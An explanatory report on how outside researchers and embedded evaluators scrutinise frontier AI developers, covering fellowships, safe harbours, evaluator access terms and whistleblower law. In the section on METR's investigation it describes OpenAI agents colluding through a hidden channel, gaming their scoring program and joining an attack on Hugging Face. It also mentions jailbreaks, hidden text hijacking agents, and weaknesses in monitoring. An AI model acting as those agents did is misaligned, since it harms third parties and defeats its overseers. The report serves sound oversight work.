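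The proponent gives each part of the case for outsiders a percentage of the whole. Reducing the dangers from companies like this one gets 15%, and pushing them to behave more responsibly gets another 15%. Acting as neutral third parties, for instance by auditing models for a government, gets 9%, and checking the companies' beliefs about their own safety gets 5%. The proponent admits the exact numbers are mostly guesswork.

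The claim that outsiders do twice as much can't be tested, because nobody can measure the value of all this work. The reasons given for it are more persuasive. A developer that tests its own model might understate the danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate the model's abilities to attract attention, so governments have good reason to want independent results. Outsiders can also embarrass a company in public. Researchers who kept finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) probably pushed developers to strengthen their defences.

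Outsiders have much less to offer a company with no safety-minded staff, because nobody there would use their methods. They also depend on companies for access to models, which the companies can withdraw. *Let's have more partial insiders* questions the assumption that only employees can have such access. For example, a company could let an outsider study a model's internal activity without giving them shares or a say over the model's release. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI have some of this access. The essay advises people seeking such access to build a reputation for keeping confidences, invest early in security, keep criticising the companies openly, and be very reluctant to give up the right to publish.

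### What developers offer outside researchers

Free use of its public models is the cheapest support a developer can offer, and it is enough to study how a model responds to questions. Fine-tuning access lets researchers train a model further and find out, for example, how easily this removes its safeguards. To study how a model reaches an answer, researchers need access to its weights or internal activity, which developers of closed models rarely share.

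The table gives the terms of several 2026 programmes, taken from the organisers' announcements and cleverhack's November list. MATS, LASR Labs and Constellation, which runs Astra, are separate from the frontier developers.

| Programme | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 | Monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring |
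| MATS | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week, plus $2,000 a week for computing; help with housing |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year; up to 30 places a year |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food, office space and travel support |
| Thinking Machines grants | Not specified | Up to $50,000 in fine-tuning credits |

Fellows at Anthropic mainly use open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI (2026) rules out giving its fellows access to its internal systems. Fellows in both programs can therefore do good general research but can't easily check what a developer claims about an unreleased model.

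Companies also recruit through their fellowships. Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers and over 40% received full-time job offers. Its 2026 cohorts began in May and July, and *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reported that another would start in late September or October.

Credits suit people who already have a salary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers them for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, but only for safety research on open-weight models. One suggested project is to make a model better at defending computer systems without making it much better at attacking them. Some larger offers have little to do with safety. In October, Google promised up to 200 European scientists access to its frontier models and $3 million in credits, according to UA.News' *Google to give 200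 European scientists access to frontier models*. Its examples were weather forecasting and mapping molecules.

### Legal protection for testing

Researchers who test a model without an invitation may break the company's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that leading developers' terms prohibited much independent safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

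Ordinary security researchers in the United States already have some legal protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, for good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes a HackerOne executive warning that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice, for instance, may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense.

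HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. It also grants researchers limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports them if someone else makes a claim against them over authorised work. The protection covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Adoption is voluntary and doesn't oblige a company to provide access to a model.

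Developers' own rules are often narrower. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only the actions needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication with the company. In March, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of safety problems as well as security flaws. A report can qualify, for example, if it shows that hidden text can hijack a user's AI agent and make it leak private information at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI sometimes runs private competitions for particular dangers such as biological weapons.

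Researchers should therefore check what a safe harbour covers before they start, whether it protects their account as well as shielding them from lawsuits, and who decides whether they acted in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found that Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, which could deter honest researchers. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper's proposal, which is unusually direct evidence that outsiders can change a developer's rules.

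### What a training grant buys

Funders often judge a training programme by how many of its graduates get safety jobs. That number can be misleading because some graduates take jobs that other capable people would have filled, an effect economists call displacement.

In an invented example, a funder pays for ten people to spend four months on safety research. At Anthropic's rates, stipends and computing cost about $125,000 a person, so the grant comes to about $1.25 million, not counting mentors or offices. Safety teams at frontier developers then hire three of the ten. Without the programme, those teams would have filled two of the posts with other candidates and left one empty.

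The grant cost $125,000 per person trained and about $417,000 per person hired. But it added only one researcher to the safety teams, at a cost of $1.25 million. In general:

cost per researcher added = grant ÷ (number hired × share of those posts that would have stayed empty)

Here that is $1.25 million ÷ (3 × 1/3). The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, including what happens to people outside the companies.

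| What would have happened, or happens next | Researchers added | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| All three posts would have stayed empty | 3 | $417,000 |
| Two posts would have stayed empty | 2 | $625,000 |
| One post would have stayed empty | 1 | $1.25 million |
| Other candidates would have filled all three | 0 | No researcher added |
| One post would have stayed empty, and one displaced candidate fills an empty safety job elsewhere | 2 across the field | $625,000 |
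| One post would have stayed empty, but the person who fills it leaves an outside safety job that nobody takes over | 0 across the field | No researcher added |

Headcount doesn't measure the quality of people's work. If the two graduates who displaced other candidates each do 20% more useful work than those candidates would have done, they add the equivalent of 0.4 of a researcher. The total rises to 1.4, and the cost per added researcher falls to about $890,000. The seven people the companies didn't hire may also do useful safety work elsewhere, and all ten may have produced good research during the programme.

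The programme's price matters just as much. At the rates that cleverhack lists for MATS, 12 weeks of stipend and computing cost $39,000 a person. If a programme at that price led to the same hires, each added researcher would cost $390,000, not counting housing and staff.

The funder could also pay researchers directly. At the salaries in the MATS Residency, $1.25 million covers roughly four to eight years of one person's work outside the companies, before benefits and computing. With training, a developer pays the graduate's salary afterwards, so training may be better value if the one added researcher stays for many years. Direct funding can also cause displacement, because the resident might have done similar work without the grant.

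A funder can get the most important missing information by asking hiring managers how long each post had been open, whether they had an acceptable second choice, and where that person went. If a team had good candidates but no budget for more staff, training another ten people would not enlarge it. The money would be better spent on independent research, unless the funder could persuade the company to create more posts.

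## Placing independent evaluators inside a company

OpenAI's agents were each supposed to work alone during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the program that would score their work, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

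METR is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and dangers of advanced AI. It could reach these findings only because OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research work on its premises. People who assess a developer from inside are called embedded evaluators. They can see evidence that outsiders rarely get through fellowships and research grants, but the company sets the terms of their access.

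### What six days inside OpenAI could show

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It had, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the way the instructions require.

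The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI also ended the study period on July 13, although agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date. The report is therefore good evidence of how the attack unfolded but poor evidence of whether something similar will happen again. METR had wanted a broader investigation. Its proposal for such investigations, published a day before the agreement, included tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, and The Decoder reports that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

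OpenAI first offered the investigators two days and about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts, the investigators pointed out the gaps in this evidence. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and supplied a much broader set of transcripts. To check that set, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript where an agent wrote each message. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Any evaluator who depends on records chosen by the company can use a check like this.

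The evaluators couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it off even to its own researchers. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR didn't catch them lying, but wasn't confident that it would have.

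### The September pledges

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which their models improve. The first step of his plan was to embed evaluators in the companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded by pledging to give evaluators "employee-like access", close to that of the company's own risk staff. Both companies later signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for an external auditor or evaluator, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

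Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

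METR made its own demands public on October 14. They included private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day, and OpenAI announced four pilots on November 16.

### Scope, staff and access

An evaluation is easier to judge if its scope is a list of claims that could prove false. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will test four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't draw out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. But a company that helps choose the claims can steer evaluators away from its weakest area. Apollo will also have access only to agreed models for agreed periods, according to UA.News'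 *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run it can set its own priorities and follow up what it finds, so it may discover failures that nobody thought to list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this scope is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. An evaluator that has to accept a narrow scope can at least publish the questions that scope excluded, as METR did after the Hugging Face incident.

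Companies also want a say over which evaluators come in. Each member of the team from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see valuable secrets. But a company could also use it to keep out a known critic, so evaluators should ask for written reasons and reserve the right to disclose how many people the company rejected.

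The conclusions evaluators can draw depend heavily on which systems and documents they see. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that a model's test results are hard to extend beyond the settings tested. Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, can help show when a behaviour appeared. Training data and reward records may help explain the behaviour, and logs of internal use show whether it occurs in real work.

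Anthropic gives METR company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. It withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Withholding architecture is the most problematic of the three exclusions, because architecture could affect how well a safeguard works. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

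Transluce's staff can ask OpenAI for more access at any time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a public account of what they asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected their conclusions. This is useful because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests.

Evaluators need to talk to employees as well as read documents, because companies don't write everything down. Anthropic's staff may share information with METR much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would therefore know about the meeting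 before an employee could report anything awkward.

### Money and conflicts of interest

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, but both accept help in kind. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace, and METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits over six days. Such help gives the company control over how much analysis the evaluator can do, even though it doesn't enrich the evaluator. METR's work went much faster after OpenAI agreed to its request for higher limits on how fast it could process data.

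Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can probably meet the financial part, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. To judge Faculty's independence, readers would need to know about the evaluation fee and any other contracts between Accenture and Anthropic.

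Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, has a different conflict. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire would be evaluating models it had helped to fix, so its findings shouldn't count as an independent evaluation of OpenAI, though the work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

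Companies worry more about leaks when evaluators work for several developers. In the autumn talks, one proposal would have stopped people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, and a second would have had company employees observe them as they worked. Exclusivity would shrink an already small pool of experts and make it harder to compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. An observer could discourage staff from speaking freely. Anthropic settled for a restriction inside METR that keeps the embedded team's material from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

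### Redaction, disputes and the right to publish

A veto lets a company suppress a whole report, so the public may never learn that an evaluation took place. Redaction does less damage, but the extent depends heavily on what the agreement lets the company remove. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public, apart from the scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the public saw less of the evidence for the conclusions. METR stated publicly that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

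METR also investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for forecasting future progress.

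Evaluators can limit the damage from redactions by insisting on narrow categories of redaction, agreed before the work starts, and on the right to describe what the company removed. Anthropic has accepted both for METR's embedded team. METR had already read the full version of an Anthropic risk report in March and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). OpenAI's terms have varied. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents last summer, but they could not independently disclose the company's redactions.

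Agreements also need a way to settle disputes. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers can't keep them from the board. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and Transluce has nowhere else to appeal if it loses there. METR can dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, which puts more pressure on the company, although readers still can't see the redacted text.

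Transluce has accepted a severe restriction by agreeing not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator could have told the public only about the other 5%.

Transluce will document the conditions of its work using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare arrangements without piecing them together from announcements and press reports, though documenting a restriction doesn't remove it. NPR identifies the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, as Transluce's head of governance. His dual role isn't a serious problem while evaluators use AEF-1 to disclose their terms, but it would become one if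 a company cited AEF-1 as proof that an evaluation was independent.

### The two companies' terms compared

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. The third adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it. OpenAI has no tiers and negotiated separately with each evaluator.

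| Company and evaluator | Work | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR (third tier) | Six people assess risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, with three excluded categories | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Anthropic and SecureBio (first tier) | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
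| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing claims about covert misbehaviour | Agreed models, code and training data; employees chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Helps monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
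| OpenAI and METR | Looks for misbehaviour in one large training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | OpenAI's general practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

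Anthropic's tiers let a new evaluator earn more freedom. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wider access and publication rights after the current review. But the company also decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the first tier has a reason to be agreeable.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk report

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it received employee-like access. On October 20 it published its review of the misalignment section of the August report, where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

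METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because their safeguards or alignment training would prevent it. This argument gets weaker as models become more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

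METR could not establish that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Its agreement with Anthropic that the risk is low is therefore a judgement about the most likely answer, and a company that quoted only the word "low" would mislead people. This limitation is also a better argument for deeper access than a general appeal to transparency, because evaluators who only read the evidence a developer has assembled will rarely find a danger the developer has missed.

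### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and whatever they didn't reach would go unreviewed. The Hugging Face investigation supports his argument, since its three investigators had to rely on AI assistants they didn't fully trust. A small team can still soundly answer a narrow question if it chooses its own sample and reports how much it covered, but the reports of six people can't show that the whole company is safe.

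Others think METR is too close to the people it assesses. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, draws on New York Post reporting that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei. It also notes that, as a student, METR's chief executive had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Amodei's brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded two organisations linked to that movement and now works at Anthropic.

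These connections give readers a reason to look for bias, but METR's published work shows little sign of leniency toward Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and wording. The October review was also blunt. A subtler bias could remain, because people who share a background may overlook the same dangers. Criticism of a company's methods doesn't reveal what both sides failed to consider. Giving the same question to a second evaluator from a different background would be a better safeguard than looking for experts with no connections in such a small field.

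A more serious worry is that companies can end an arrangement. They also choose their evaluators and, without legislation or agreed standards, can largely dictate the terms. METR wrote in its Hugging Face report that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report, although METR stands by its conclusions. Its $71 million protects it against the loss of a client's fees, but donors can't replace lost access to unreleased models.

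Critics also say that OpenAI's pilots don't keep Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators have very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, made similar criticisms. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from its pledge.

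OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Even if all of this is true, the pledge may not have been kept. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to understate its access, says that access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It plans a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027, but the two haven't settled the details. That agreement will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions than the pilots, particularly if it lets Transluce publish results about internal models and speak to employees whom managers did not select.

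### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers before they reach the public. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Clubic report the comparison, and Clubic notes that Anthropic calls it imperfect.

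The comparison with bank examiners explains well why evaluators need to work inside the company, but it fits less well once they find a problem. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, so a bank can't choose them or remove them after a critical report, and the regulator can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can only publish its findings and hope that the company, its investors or a government will act. Krell adds that big banks get whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate, and that supervisors have had decades to refine their procedures.

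Embedded evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners. METR, for example, can tell the public what it thinks, while bank examiners generally report to their regulator in confidence.

A developer could copy more of the banking model without waiting for a law. It could guarantee evaluators a fixed term that managers can't cut short, let a board committee or an outside body choose them, and promise a written response to each serious finding by a set date. An evaluator with enough standing to refuse a bad offer could require these terms before agreeing to work inside the company.

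## Protecting employees who raise concerns or work with outsiders

Embedded evaluators need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to do so. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

An employee who sees a danger can tell a manager, use the company's reporting channel, go to the board or contact a regulator. Some consult an outside expert or speak to the press instead, usually with much less legal protection. Even a protected report may achieve nothing. Twenty House Democrats told OpenAI in a letter that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had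 to move fast so the models could ship on time, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

### Non-disparagement agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. After press coverage, OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements.

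In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers they feared were still legal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to block criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

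Critics objected most strongly to the request about public disclosure. Granting it would let employees release secrets on their own judgement, and an employee who judged badly could give a rival or a hostile government something dangerous. The letter would allow disclosure only after other routes had failed, but this only partly answers the objection, because the employee would also decide whether they had failed. The objection is weak against confidential reports to a regulator, and American lawmakers have mostly limited protection to such reports.

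Companies changed some of their terms. Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, but promised in its October 2024 policy that no such clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published such a policy in full.

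Google DeepMind shared its policy privately in the institute's 2026 survey. That helps the institute grade the company, but a researcher considering a job there can't read the terms. Even a published policy doesn't show whether employees trust it.

### What the law protects

The table compares three sets of rules. California's combine SB 53 with the state's general whistleblower law. The federal Act is still a bill.

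| Who receives the report | California | EU directive | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Yes | Yes, through the company's channel | Yes |
| Board committee | Probably, though the text doesn't name boards | Depends on the company's channel | Probably |
| Regulator or attorney general | Yes | Yes, without reporting internally first | Yes |
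| Member of Congress | Unclear | Not applicable | Yes |
| Outside expert or evaluator | No | Only if the rules for going public apply | No |
| Press | No explicit protection | In limited circumstances | No |

A "yes" still depends on who the employee is and what they report.

California's SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a theft of model weights that causes harm. The definition of "covered employee" could include everyone who works on information security or only some members of the safety team, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, and a court may have to decide which.

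Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law. But the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out doesn't count, whatever its scale.

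Any employee, covered or not, can report a breach of the law to a government agency, including a breach of SB 53's other duties. For example, an engineer who reasonably believes that a large developer has published a misleading account of its safety practices can report it without showing that anyone is in danger.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires them to send monthly updates to the person who made a report and to share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. LawAI warns that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify the person. An employee also needs only good faith to use the channel, but "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation, so someone could use it properly and still have no claim if the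 company identified them and retaliated.

An employee who sues has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and has to consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees. These rules deter retaliation more than the fine does, which is at most $10,000.

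SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. An earlier version covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them, according to the California Legislature. This is a serious gap, because companies often hire contractors to attack and test their models. The law also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done so, so employees elsewhere should check whether the law covers their company.

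The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. People can report to their company or go directly to the authorities, and the European AI Office accepts anonymous reports. They can also go public if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time.

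The directive protects people who report actual or likely breaches of EU law, but not those who report danger in general. This limit may matter less for the most capable models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and failing to do so is itself a breach. A bigger obstacle is that each member state implements the directive through its own law, so a researcher employed in San Francisco may have no claim.

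The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would protect AI workers, including contractors and former staff, who report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who won a retaliation case could get their job back with double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

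The Hugging Face attack shows why the federal bill's lower threshold matters. Under California's catastrophic-risk rule, a safety researcher who foresaw the attack could have gone to the state's attorney general only if they had reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Under the federal bill, the researcher would need only to reasonably believe that OpenAI was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

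Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to speed the original bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the defence bill was also unfinished after the midterm elections.

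A separate House package could replace state laws on frontier AI, including California's, with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). An early draft had its own whistleblower protections, so employees could gain or lose protection, depending on the final text.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Korbak and Mikita Balesni were lead authors on a 2025 paper about chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and had signed a petition to slow AI development. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

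The fullest account comes from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies to avoid these designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one in August. Balesni says he discussed the second proposal with a board member and a senior executive, then removed company secrets and shared it with Greenblatt. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

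Korbak was in contact with Greenblatt about a different matter, because METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. The two communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Within OpenAI, Korbak had argued that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

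On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, the company called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Journal broke the news on October 1.

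The researchers describe three different explanations.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that were still changing | The company had not approved Signal, but its use wasn't the only reason |
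| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni wrote that the company had punished them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Scripps News.

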